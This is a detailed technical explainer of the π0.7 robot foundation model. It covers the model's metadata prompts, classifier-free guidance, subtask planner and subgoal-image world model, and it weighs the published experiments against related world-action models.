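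Length is an imperfect measure of pace. A large carrot takes longer to peel than a small one at the same pace, and an attempt that fails after 30 seconds is shorter than any success. The quality score can distinguish a quick failure from a quick success. The prompt doesn't include the elapsed time, and the image history covers only about the last five seconds, so π0.7 probably can't tell whether it is on schedule. It can learn only the general pace that goes with a label.

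The mistake field marks a part of the recording in which the robot did something wrong, such as missing a grasp or starting the wrong subtask. This is useful because a poor episode can still contain plenty of good work. If an operator drops the peeler and then picks it up neatly, the field is "true" for the drop and presumably "false" for the recovery. The model can then learn the recovery without also learning to drop the peeler.

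The control mode is either "joint" or "ee", short for end-effector, and has no bearing on how well the robot works.

All six fields are ordinary text, so the network needs no extra parts to read them. OpenTau, for example, joins the three metadata fields into one string and sends it through the tokeniser. Nothing in Gemma's pretraining links "8000" to a speed of peeling, so the backbone has to learn that link from robot recordings. It can do so only if the recordings of a task differ in length.

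Developers can also create that variation artificially. The method in *TempoVLA* (2026) changes the speed of recorded motions before training and gives the model the chosen speed as an input. The paper reports that the resulting model could work faster or slower than normal and also improved at normal speed. A separate vision-language model could change the speed setting during a task. Ai and colleagues instead rely on differences already in their data and choose one speed for each task.

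### The policy that writes subtasks

In autonomous runs, the high-level policy, a second model that also started from Gemma 3 4B, updates the subtask field while the robot works. Ai and colleagues run it in a separate thread, and the VLA always uses the latest subtask available. The arms therefore don't stop while the high-level policy generates text, but for a moment after finishing a step they may still be following the old instruction.

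The split comes from MEM, in which Torne and colleagues divide the problem roughly as

$$\pi(A, u, M' \mid O, M, \ell) \approx \pi_{\text{low}}(A \mid O, u, \ell)\;\; \pi_{\text{high}}(u, M' \mid O, M, \ell)$$

Here $u$ is the next subtask, $M$ is a text summary of what the robot has done so far, and $M'$ is the updated summary. The low-level policy uses several seconds of images, and the high-level policy keeps track of events over many minutes.

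To get training examples of these summaries, Torne and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf language model the list of subtasks in a recording, each marked as a success or a failure. They asked it to keep only the information that still mattered. For instance, a summary can usually omit the colours of three bowls and record only that the robot put them in the top right cabinet. Shorter summaries are faster to generate and reduce the differences between training and real use.

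π0.7 may not have kept the summaries. Ai and colleagues list the inputs of one version of the high-level policy as the robot's observations, the task and the past subtask instructions. Those past instructions could replace a summary on shorter jobs. OpenTau's *Models*, the documentation for Tensor Auto's code, describes a planner that writes a summary along with each subtask. Developers train this planner separately from the VLA, using only the cross-entropy loss on its text.

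A person can replace the high-level policy by giving instructions live, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues call this coaching. It needs no change to the VLA, because live instructions enter through the same field as the subtask descriptions in its training data, which people also wrote. Researchers can then fine-tune a high-level policy for the new task on the recorded instructions, without collecting new arm movements.

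### Leaving fields out during training

A user may not have a value for every field, so π0.7 also trains on incomplete prompts. The software removes all the metadata from 15% of examples. It also removes each of the three metadata fields individually with a probability of 5%. If all these draws are independent and the recording has a full set of labels, the probability that all three fields remain is

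$$0.85 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.73$$

| Metadata left in the prompt | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| all three fields | 72.9% |
| two fields | 11.5% |
| one field | 0.6% |
| none | 15.0% |

Each metadata field, such as quality, is present in about 81% of training examples. Many examples have all the fields and a fair number have none, but almost none have just one. A prompt that set only the speed would therefore be one of the kinds π0.7 was trained on least.

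Subgoal images are in 25% of examples. In 30% of those, the software removes the subtask text, because an image often gives the same information in more detail. Of all examples, 7.5% have images but no subtask text, and only about 13% have images, subtask text and all three metadata fields.

The prompt always includes a label for the control mode, joint or end-effector. The two kinds of command use the same output numbers for different things, so the model needs the label to determine which kind to produce.

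### Settings on the robot

When π0.7 controls a robot, quality is always set to 5 and mistake to "false". Ai and colleagues set the speed for each task to the 15th percentile of that task's episode lengths. With 100 peeling recordings sorted from shortest to longest, this is roughly the length of the 15th. This prompts the model to work fast, but at a speed with a reasonable number of training examples. The shortest recordings may be failures or lucky cases, and a speed that no one reached would be outside the training data.

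These settings never change during a run. If the robot drops the peeler, the label in the prompt stays "false". That is probably right for the next few seconds, because the model should reproduce a recovery rather than another fumble.

Asking for a good result has a known weakness, though, because the label doesn't distinguish skill from luck. An episode can be short and tidy because the operator was skilled or because the shirt came out of the basket nearly flat. Some of the motions that π0.7 associates with fast, high-quality work may therefore just be motions that suit easy starting positions. The camera images reduce this problem, since they show the model how the shirt is lying.

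### Strengthening the labels with guidance

A label in the prompt makes good motions more likely, and classifier-free guidance (CFG) can strengthen the effect without more training. Ho and Salimans introduced CFG for image generators in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They randomly removed the label from some training images, so one network learned to generate images with and without a label. When generating an image, they computed both predictions and exaggerated the difference the label made. This made the images more typical of the label but less varied.

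π0.7 can use the same method because its training also removes parts of the prompt. With $C$ for the full prompt and $C_0$ for the reduced one, the formula in the π0.7 paper is

$$\nabla_A \log \pi_\theta(A \mid O, C) + \beta\,\big(\nabla_A \log \pi_\theta(A \mid O, C) - \nabla_A \log \pi_\theta(A \mid O, C_0)\big)$$

Each gradient is the direction in which to change the actions to make them more probable under that prompt. The action expert predicts velocities instead of these gradients, but the same combination works for velocities:

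$$\hat v = v_C + \beta\,(v_C - v_0)$$

Guidance could apply to any removable part of the prompt. Ai and colleagues apply it to the metadata in dexterous tasks, with $\beta$ set to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. $C_0$ is then presumably the same prompt without the speed, quality and mistake metadata.

In the earlier flow-matching example, one of the 700 numbers in a chunk started at −1.0, and a velocity of 1.4 took it to the right command, 0.4. Suppose that this is the prediction with the labels, and that without them the velocity is 1.0, which leads to a command of 0.0. With $\beta = 1.7$, the guided velocity is

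$$1.4 + 1.7 \times (1.4 - 1.0) = 2.08$$

If each prediction keeps pointing to its original command, the number ends at 1.08, well past 0.4 and outside the range from −1 to 1 that contains nearly all the scaled training commands. The example uses a deliberately large gap between the two predictions, but it shows why too much guidance is risky. Amin and colleagues, who used guidance with π\*0.6, found that high weights push the actions to the edge of what the model has learned and can make the motion too aggressive.

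Their formula differs from the one in the π0.7 paper. It starts from the prediction without the label:

$$\hat v = v_0 + \beta\,(v_C - v_0)$$

This version gives the ordinary labelled prediction at $\beta = 1$, while the π0.7 version gives it at $\beta = 0$, so the same weight has a stronger effect in the π0.7 version.

| Weight $\beta$ | Velocity with the π0.7 formula | Velocity with the π\*0.6 formula |
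|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| 1.7 | 2.08 | 1.68 |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.88 |

Both papers call their weights moderate. Amin and colleagues suggest 1.5 to 2.5, but the three π0.7 weights would be 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2 on their scale. Either π0.7 uses stronger guidance than its predecessor, or the first term in its formula is a misprint for the prediction without metadata. A misprint seems more likely to me because the weights as printed are close to the range Amin and colleagues suggest. But π0.7's formula has the same form as Ho and Salimans's original, so it could be intentional.

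Guidance favours whole motions that are more common in good episodes than in the data overall. Suppose a firm grasp makes up 50% of recorded grasps but 80% of those with good labels. The labels alone raise its probability to 80%. With $\beta = 1.7$, ideal guidance would raise it to about 91% with the π\*0.6 formula and 98% with the π0.7 one.

Guidance needs two predictions at every flow step, which could nearly double the action expert's computation. Ai and colleagues compute both in a single run by putting the two versions of the prompt into one sequence as separate branches. The attention mask stops each branch from attending to the other. The images and the text before the metadata are identical in both versions, so the branches can share them.

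### What happens without the labels

Ai and colleagues trained two reduced versions of π0.7 and tested them on the four tasks from the π\*0.6 work: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building boxes. One version had no episode metadata in its prompts. The other had the metadata but none of the autonomous recordings from earlier evaluations, so it couldn't learn from the specialists' runs.

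| Autonomous recordings in training | With metadata | Without metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | full π0.7, best on all four tasks | worse |
| No | worse | not reported |

The full model did better than both reduced versions in success rate and, by a wider margin, in throughput (successes per hour). That makes sense because a model without a speed label has to reproduce both slow and fast recordings, and a model without the specialists' runs has fewer fast recordings to learn from.

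The labels and the autonomous recordings both help. Ai and colleagues also argue that the recordings are so useful because the labels distinguish good behaviour from bad. Testing this would require the missing fourth version, to show how much the recordings help a model without labels. If removing the recordings improved an unlabelled model, or hardly changed it, the argument would be much stronger.

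Physical Intelligence's laundry experiment comes closer to testing the effect of metadata. The company took recordings of people operating robots to fold T-shirts and shorts, and ranked them by speed and fold quality. It made four training sets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of the data. It then trained eight models from scratch, one with metadata and one without for each set.

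Models trained with metadata kept improving as the set of recordings grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell, while models trained without it could get worse when the weaker recordings were added. Each pair of models had the same recordings and the same network, so the difference comes from the labels. This is the paper's best evidence that labels make poor recordings useful, and I find it fairly convincing for this one task. The weaker recordings probably help because they include more situations than the best demonstrations do, such as a badly crumpled shirt or a missed grasp.

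The experiment doesn't show that poor recordings are as useful as good ones. Each larger set also contained worse data, and the experiment didn't test adding the same amount of high-quality data instead. A company deciding whether to keep recordings of old failures or pay for new demonstrations would need that comparison. The experiment also used only human-operated recordings, so it doesn't directly test the value of autonomous ones.

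Both experiments leave another uncertainty about where the benefit comes from. A model with metadata has at least three advantages:

1. It can separate good recordings from bad ones during training.
2. The prompt can ask for good behaviour on the robot.
3. Guidance can strengthen that request.

A model without metadata has none of these. Ai and colleagues use guidance in dexterous tasks, so it may account for part of the difference. Two tests could separate the effects without a new model: running the full π0.7 with guidance turned off, and running it with no metadata in the prompt. The paper gives results for neither. An earlier test of π0.5 suggests the second result could be surprising, because much of the benefit of subtasks remained when the robot ran without them.

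### The cost of labelling

The paper also has no separate results for the speed, quality and mistake labels. Software can produce the speed label by counting the steps in a recording, but a person has to watch the recording to label quality and mistakes. If speed provided most of the benefit, most of that human work would be unnecessary. The large differences in throughput are consistent with this, but better grasps and fewer mistakes also raise throughput.

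Ai and colleagues describe the human annotation as coarse and don't say how many hours it took, but π\*0.6 gives a rough idea of the scale. Amin and colleagues trained that model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Watching 20,000 hours at four times normal speed would take 5,000 hours, or between two and three years of full-time work for one person. Writing the subtask descriptions would take longer, since someone has to find where each step begins and ends.

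Filtering recordings also takes work, because someone has to decide which ones are good enough to keep. Ai and colleagues describe that work as laborious and specific to each task. Once a person has judged an episode, writing down a score takes almost no extra effort and saves the recording from deletion. Metadata therefore adds the most work for a company that would otherwise have used its recordings without checking them.

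Human scores can also be inconsistent. One annotator may give a 4 where another would give a 5, and the standard for making espresso may differ from the standard for folding laundry. The paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed. Occasional disagreement probably does little harm in a large dataset, but if standards differ systematically between tasks, "quality 5" in the prompt would mean different things for different tasks.

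A value function like the one in Recap could take over some of this work, since people would only have to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues ran theirs during training, which added little overhead. In pretraining, they set the threshold for the positive label so that about 30% of the demonstration data met it. For the specialists, they usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts met it, but only 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot.

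In *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), a value model estimates the quality of the recorded actions, and the software adds each estimate as text to the instruction. This gives the VLA the same kind of input as π0.7's quality field without requiring people to score every episode. However, an error in the value model can mislabel thousands of recordings in the same way, so people would still need to check a sample of its work.

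## Subgoal images from a separate image model

Subgoal images show how the scene should look shortly after a step succeeds. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", an instruction that leaves out where the gripper should hold the handle and at what angle. In the subgoal images, the front view shows where the door should end up, and the wrist views show where each gripper should be. Images can also capture things that are hard to put into words, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt.

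### Working out the motion between two pictures

For example, the current wrist image might show an open gripper in front of the fridge handle, and the subgoal image might show it closed around the handle from the left. The subgoal image already specifies the grasp, so π0.7 only has to find the motion that leads from the first image to the second. Roboticists call this problem inverse dynamics.

With $G$ for the subgoal images, $u$ for the subtask, $O$ for the observations and $A$ for the action chunk, the problem splits like this:

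$$p(A \mid O, u) = \int p(G \mid O, u)\; p(A \mid O, u, G)\, dG$$

The factor $p(G \mid O, u)$ describes which result to aim for, and $p(A \mid O, u, G)$ describes how to reach it. π0.7 has to model both unless it is given subgoal images, in which case the world model generates images of one likely result and π0.7 predicts the actions to reach it.

Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 trained much faster on examples with subgoal images, so it needed fewer of them. They give this as the reason for including images in only 25% of examples.

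### How the world model draws a subgoal

The world model started as BAGEL, an open image model from the Chinese company ByteDance that can answer questions about pictures, edit them and generate new ones. BAGEL's weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *BAGEL 7B MoT*, so other developers can build on them too. Ai and colleagues call their version lightweight, although it has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7.

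*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BAGEL as a mixture of two 7-billion-parameter transformers, one for understanding text and images and one for generating images. The two exchange information through attention, much as the backbone and action expert do in π0.7. In a smaller test, Deng and colleagues found that separate weights gave a lower training error than a single transformer that handled everything, especially for image generation.

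The world model receives every camera image in two forms. A vision transformer (ViT) turns the image into tokens that are useful for recognising objects. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a grid of numbers that keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. To draw the same kitchen with only the fridge door moved, the model has to recognise the door and reproduce everything around it.

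The ViT splits a 448×336-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, and the VAE splits a 512×384-pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide, so both produce a grid of 32×24 = 768 tokens. Three camera views, each encoded by both the ViT and the VAE, plus the three images the model is generating, come to 9 × 768 = 6,912 tokens. Ai and colleagues give the length of the whole sequence as nearly 10,000 tokens. Most of the difference probably comes from classifier-free guidance, which needs extra copies of the unfinished images.

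The world model draws by flow matching, the method that the action expert uses for motion. If $G$ is now the compressed form of the three target pictures, $\epsilon$ is noise and $G^{\tau} = \tau G + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, the training objective is

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert w_{\psi}(G^{\tau}, \tau, O, u, m) - (G-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $w_\psi$ is the world model's predicted velocity and $m$ is the episode metadata. The target images are the camera images from the end of the current subtask. For "open the fridge door", they are the last frames before the next subtask begins. Including $m$ as an input lets the prompt specify the result of a fast, high-quality attempt. However, the paper's appendix doesn't list the metadata among the inputs, so the final model may not use it.

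Physical Intelligence trained the world model on robot recordings and first-person video of people doing tasks. The company used only recordings with especially good subtask labels, because image quality depended heavily on the labels, particularly on how accurately they marked the start and end of each step. A label that ended two seconds late would teach the model to draw the start of the next step. The company also mixed in public image-editing and video datasets to preserve what BAGEL had already learned.

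Human video probably doesn't train the action expert, but it can still influence the robot's motion through the world model. The world model can learn from the video what an open fridge or a wiped table looks like, and generate subgoal images that show it.

### The debt to SuSIE

*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto et al., 2023) introduced SuSIE, a method that divides the work in the same way. The paper's first author, Kevin Black, later worked on π0 and π0.7. The team fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a photo according to a written instruction, on robot recordings and about 75,000 clips of people handling objects. Given the current camera image and a command, the fine-tuned model generated an image of the scene a short time later. A separate policy, which never received the command, moved the arm to match that image.

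One test used a plastic bell pepper, which is light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. SuSIE put it in the right container in 50% of trials. RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter VLA trained on far more robot data, succeeded in none.

SuSIE also did better than a policy that was given a real photo of the finished task and succeeded in 5% of the bell pepper trials. The photo was accurate, but it showed the pepper already in the container, so it didn't help with the grasp, while SuSIE's generated image of the next few moments did. This is a good argument for generating an image of the end of each subtask, as π0.7's world model does, rather than the end of the whole task.

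π0.7 differs from SuSIE in that its policy usually receives the text as well as the picture. If the picture is poor, the instruction is still there.

### Real and generated pictures in training

When a training example includes a subgoal image, the image can be a real frame from later in the same recording. With probability 0.25, Ai and colleagues take the frame from the end of the subtask, which matches what the world model generates. With probability 0.75, they take it from a random moment between zero and four seconds ahead. This variety prepares π0.7 for subgoals at different distances, since the robot gets closer to the state shown in an image while using that image.

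Some of these frames show part of the motion that π0.7 has to predict. An action chunk covers one second on most of the robots, so a quarter of the randomly timed frames, or about 19% of all the real frames, fall within the chunk.

Real frames are also better than generated pictures, because they are sharp and always show something the robot achieved moments later. A generated picture might show a bent spoon or a gripper in an impossible position, and a model trained only on real frames could steer the robot to match such errors exactly. Ai and colleagues therefore also trained π0.7 on many pictures generated by the world model.

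Training on generated pictures probably has a drawback, because they can contradict the recorded motion. For example, the operator may have gripped the handle from the left while the world model drew a grip from the right. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a different robot model. That model's training error was much higher with generated futures than with real ones from the recordings, because the generated futures could show a different motion from the recorded one. π0.7's mixture of real and generated pictures looks like a compromise. Real frames teach the model to follow a picture closely, and generated ones teach it not to rely on every detail.

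### Algorithm 1: drawing while the robot moves

The paper's Algorithm 1 sets out how the parts work together on the robot. For the fridge door, the steps are:

1. The high-level policy or a person supplies the subtask "open the fridge door".
2. The world model draws the first subgoal images from the current camera views, the subtask and the metadata.
3. π0.7 generates an action chunk from the full prompt, and the robot starts to move.
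4. The software requests new subgoal images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed since the last ones.
5. The world model draws them in the background. π0.7 keeps generating chunks, always with the latest finished images.

The four-second interval also comes from SuSIE. If the door is still closed after four seconds, the world model generates another image of the open door from newer camera images, so the robot's goal stays the same.

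The image model takes 1.25 seconds to generate one set of subgoal images on four H100 GPUs, or 50 milliseconds for each of the 25 flow steps. Physical Intelligence reduced the time by splitting the network across the four GPUs, lowering the precision of its large matrix multiplications to 8 bits and using a faster version of attention. π0.7 runs on another H100.

At 50 commands a second, 1.25 seconds is about 62 control steps. In that time, the VLA starts two to four new chunks, and an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 25 centimetres. Waiting for each subgoal image would slow the robot a lot, but if it keeps moving, it has to work from an old image.

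### Outdated and wrong pictures

An old subgoal image often does no harm because it shows the end of the subtask. For example, a goal image of an open fridge door would look much the same whether the arm is now 30 centimetres from the handle or already at it.

A change of subtask is riskier. Suppose the robot has opened the door and the next instruction is "pick up the plate". For at least 1.25 seconds, the prompt combines the new text with a picture of the open door. π0.7 has seen few training examples of this, because the real frames in its training come from the present or the future, never from a completed step. But the old picture looks almost like the current scene, as do training frames from a fraction of a second ahead. In those examples the recorded motion continues past the pictured moment, so a matching picture shouldn't make π0.7 stop, and the most likely result is a short hesitation.

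Changes that the robot didn't cause can take longer to appear in the subgoal image. If someone moves the plate just after the world model receives its camera images, the subgoal image is already out of date when it arrives 1.25 seconds later. The next one arrives 6.5 seconds after the plate moved if the four-second refresh interval starts when the first image arrives, or 5.25 seconds after if it starts at the request. The live camera images show the plate's new position much sooner, so until then π0.7 has to act on camera images and a subgoal that conflict.

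The harm from a wrong subgoal image should depend on what is wrong with it. The SuSIE policy still worked fairly well when the image model added background objects that weren't there, apparently because the policy relied mostly on the gripper and the target. An image of the gripper holding the wrong object would be worse. π0.7 might well follow it, because it sometimes trains with an image and no subtask text and so has learned to follow images on their own.

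A picture can also show the right object in a position the robot can't reach. Black and colleagues identified this as a weakness of SuSIE, whose image model had no information about what its policy could do. π0.7's world model and VLA are separated in the same way. Training on generated pictures helps the VLA adapt to the world model's mistakes, but nothing in the published recipe trains the world model to account for the VLA's mistakes. Ai and colleagues don't report a test with deliberately wrong or delayed pictures, which would be easy to run and would show how much π0.7 relies on them.

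### Tests with and without subgoal images

Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 both with and without generated images on several kinds of instruction.

| Test | Example | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Complex references | "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | better |
| Reverse Fridge to Microwave | move food from the microwave to the fridge | critical for success |
| Coached kitchen tasks | load a sweet potato into an air fryer | better |
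| New short tasks | spin a desk fan, wipe headphones with a cloth | about the same |

π0.7 and the company's earlier models all succeeded at simple instructions such as "pick up the spoon", which left little room for improvement. On instructions with complex references, π0.7 did better than the earlier models even without subgoal images, and better still with them.

"Reverse Fridge to Microwave" tests whether the robot can reverse a task from its training data. The recordings show robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from a microwave to a fridge. The robot gets one point each for opening and closing the microwave, opening and closing the fridge, taking the plate out and putting it away. A model that has learned the usual order can ignore the written instruction and repeat that order. A picture of the plate in the fridge makes that harder, because the usual motion doesn't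 produce the result shown in the prompt.

The new short tasks fit this explanation. Wiping headphones is unfamiliar, but the instruction is clear and the model has no strong habit that conflicts with it. Subgoal images seem to help most when it is hard to work out what the instruction means for the scene.

So the robot may need BAGEL's ability to interpret instructions more than its pictures. For "the object I would use to eat soup", a language model could rewrite the instruction as "pick up the spoon", which π0.7 can already follow. This would take far less computation than generating three pictures. It would probably help less with the microwave, where the wording is already plain. Ai and colleagues don't compare pictures with rewritten text, so the gain on complex references isn't clear evidence that the pictures themselves help.

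These tests also measure only the effect of giving π0.7 subgoal images while the robot runs. Every version was trained with subgoal images, and that training may have improved π0.7 even when it runs without them. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a version trained without subgoal images.

### World-action models

Several other groups use one network to predict both images and actions. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a world-action model as one that jointly learns to control a robot and to predict future observations. Many of these models start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model.

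NVIDIA's DreamZero is an example. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLAs generalise well over meanings but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions in new places. A video generator has been trained on video of a great deal of motion, so it may be a better starting point for learning to move.

| Design | Where the prediction happens | What it generates on the robot |
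|---|---|---|
| Joint world-action model, such as DreamZero | same network as the actions | video and actions together |
| Video-first world-action model | same network or a linked one | video, then actions |
| Fast-WAM | same network, in training only | actions |
| π0.7 with its world model | separate network | still pictures every few seconds, and actions throughout |

Because π0.7 keeps the world model separate from the VLA, Physical Intelligence can replace the world model or switch it off without rebuilding the VLA, and slow image generation doesn't delay the arms. The disadvantage is that the VLA receives only finished images from BAGEL. In a world-action model, the part that generates actions can use the video network's internal activations, which may contain information about motion that a still image lacks.

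### Does the robot need to imagine the future?

A world-action model may not need to generate future video while the robot works. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that learning to predict video could improve the model's internal activations, or the predicted video could help it choose an action. They built versions of one model to separate these effects. All start from the same 5-billion-parameter video generator and have a 1-billion-parameter action expert. The researchers scored the versions by success rate on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

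| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, generates only actions (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never learns to predict video on robot data | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation on the robot made almost no difference to scores, while leaving video prediction out of training lowered them by several points. Skipping generation also cut the time for one run from 810 milliseconds in the video-first version to 190. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the other three.

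Galaxea, a Chinese robot company, built its G0.7 model on the same idea and announced it on 24 November 2026. *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (roughly, "Galaxea's new-generation embodied foundation model G0.7") reports that the model can run with or without generating the future (杨, 2026). On real pick-and-place tasks with no task-specific training, it succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts either way. After further training on individual tasks, average progress was 87.3% without the generated future and 87.8% with it. Skipping the generation step made the model about 7.6 times faster, at 60 milliseconds per action chunk.

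The tie at 39 doesn't rule out a real difference of 10 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed with 75 attempts each. The result also isn't fully independent of Fast-WAM, since all four of that paper's authors list Galaxea as an affiliation.

Kapoor and colleagues found a large difference between Fast-WAM and a video-first model on unfamiliar tasks and surroundings. They trained both on DROID, with the same video generator and action experts of the same size. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first model in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. On LIBERO, where the tests resemble the training data, the two were within about a percentage point of each other, much as Yuan and colleagues had found.

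Fast-WAM's failures in those tests resembled π0.7's. It handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or abandoned the right object after missing a grasp. The underlying video generator could still predict sensible futures in the same scenes, so the action expert wasn't using what the video generator had learned.

But an unfinished picture of the future can also work. Kapoor and colleagues trained their video model to do most of the generation in a single pass, and gave the action expert the activations from that pass. This method, iWAM, reached 93.3% in the DROID simulation and 85.0% on the real robot with a simplified action expert. The action expert seems to need information about one particular future, even a rough one.

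G0.7's success on new tasks without a generated future is harder to explain, but its training data may be the reason. Adding video of people at work raised its success rate on one robot from 12% to 54%, so it may have learned from examples what the smaller DROID models could only get from a generated future. Its tests also covered only picking things up and putting them down.

These results apply only indirectly to π0.7. Fast-WAM and G0.7 can skip generating an image because their action experts still use a network that has learned to predict video. Jiang and colleagues found that Fast-WAM scored more than 20 points lower on RoboTwin when it started without a pretrained video generator. The action expert in π0.7 attends to a backbone that started from Gemma, which can't generate images, and the published training recipe doesn't include image prediction for that backbone. What BAGEL learned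 from video and image editing reaches the robot only through finished images, so switching off the world model removes all of it.

The savings would also be smaller for π0.7 than for a video-first model, which makes the robot wait for every prediction. A robot running π0.7 keeps moving while the world model generates images. Removing the subgoal images would free four GPUs, but it would shorten the VLA's run of up to 127 milliseconds only by the time spent processing them. To test the objection on π0.7, Physical Intelligence could train the backbone to predict the subgoal images and then run it without the world model. If that version could still move the food from the microwave to the fridge, the robot wouldn't need the images.

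## What the experiments show about the design

Physical Intelligence ran all the published tests of π0.7 itself, on its own robots, and mostly compared the model with its earlier ones. Ai and colleagues give most of the results as bar charts, so it is usually easier to see which model did better than to see by how much.

### Dexterous tasks

π0.7 competed with the π\*0.6 specialists, which had improved through practice, on their four laundry, espresso and box-building tasks. The measures were success rate and throughput, and an attempt succeeded only if the robot did the whole job. For espresso, it had to dispense and tamp the grounds, lock the portafilter into the correct part of the machine, extract a double shot, put the cup on a saucer and move it to the right.

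π0.7 had about the same success rates as the specialists, and higher throughput with button-up shirts and boxes. On six other tasks, it came close to specialists that the company had made by fine-tuning π0.6 on demonstrations. These tasks had points for partial progress. Replacing a trash bag was worth 12, with three points each for getting the can out from under the sink, removing the old bag, fitting the new one and putting the can back. The others were making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out, driving through a self-closing door, slicing a zucchini and peeling vegetables.

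One network of about 5 billion parameters therefore has the capacity to do at least ten difficult tasks about as well as a separate specialist for each. This doesn't show that the parts added since π0.6 produced the result, because π0.7 trained on the π\*0.6 specialists' runs and did worse on all four of their tasks when trained without autonomous recordings. π0.7 can work faster than the specialists it learned from partly because its speed label is set to the pace of the quicker episodes.

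### Tasks that need memory

Torne and colleagues, who developed the memory system, had fine-tuned π0.6, with memory added, for individual tasks. π0.7 matched or outperformed those models without any fine-tuning. One task was to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. Another was to place three mugs on the tray of a coffee machine, one at a time and each only once.

These tasks come closest to testing a single part of the network, the history encoder, because the current camera images often don't show which mugs have already been on the tray. But the specialists have the same kind of encoder, so comparing against them can't show how much the encoder contributes.

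The image history also covers only about five seconds, and swapping three mugs almost certainly takes longer. The high-level policy can receive a list of past subtask instructions, which may supply the missing information. Running the mug task without the image history would be a simple check. π0.7's training prepared it to work without it, but Ai and colleagues report no such run.

### Instructions in unfamiliar rooms

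To test how well π0.7 follows instructions, Ai and colleagues wrote 14 scenarios for four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. The score was the share of all instructions that the robot followed correctly, and π0.7 scored far higher than π0.5 or π0.6.

Another test, "Reverse Bussing", asked the robot to reverse how tables were cleared in the training data. The robots in those recordings put trash in the trash can and dishes in a bussing bin, a container for dirty tableware. The test gave one point for each of seven dishes or utensils put in the trash can and each of five pieces of trash put in the bussing bin. A robot that sorted the objects as usual would score 0 out of 12, so a good score is clear evidence that the instruction affected what the robot did. π0.7 again did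 much better than the earlier models.

### Moving a task to another robot

Ai and colleagues also tested tasks on robots that had no training data for them.

| Task | Robot in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table (7 points) | several types | two lightweight arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Put a pouch in a backpack (3 points) | two UR5e arms | two lightweight arms | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 did badly |
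| Nest three food containers and stack their lids (6 points) | two UR5e arms | two lightweight arms | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 did badly |
| Put two shirts in a grocery bag (4 points) | two lightweight arms | one UR5e arm | π0.7 far ahead |
| Fold towels and T-shirts (6 points for a T-shirt) | two lightweight arms | two UR5e arms | π0.7 ahead, and better still with subgoal images |

For the backpack and the food containers, the big improvement came with π0.6. That model introduced Gemma 3, the larger action expert and probably larger images, which hints only weakly that the network itself matters, because π0.6 also added data from several robot platforms. More variety in robots would be expected to help with transfer.

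The robots in the test moved differently from those in the recordings. When operators bagged shirts with two lightweight arms, they held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. The single UR5e arm, which is taller, put the shirts in by itself. For folding, operators had approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, while π0.7 used a vertical grasp on the UR5e arms.

Ai and colleagues say that the model discovered these strategies. They are impressive, but π0.7 had trained on other tasks with UR5e arms, so it may have combined motions from those tasks with a goal learned from the smaller robot. In the bagging task, the robot also had no second arm, so it could not copy the original method.

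Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model can adapt to a completely new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. π0.7 needed no examples of the task on the robot it was transferred to, but it already had other recordings from that type of robot. Because the tests differ, the results don't show which model transfers better.

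### The shirt-folding study

For comparison with the folding results, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's operators to do the same task by remote control. The ten were among the most experienced 2% of its operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience across all robots. All ten had a lot of experience with the lightweight two-armed robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each operator made three attempts, with no practice before the first.

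The shirt started flat on the table, and the time limit was the same as for π0.7. Each of three folds was worth one point if the edge landed within five inches of its target. The finished shirt could earn another three points for quality. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points.

| | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

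The robot's results come from π0.7 and the much larger world model working together. Without the world model's images, π0.7 could still fold shirts but did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues suggest that the world model helps by generating images of grasps and cloth positions that would suit the larger robot.

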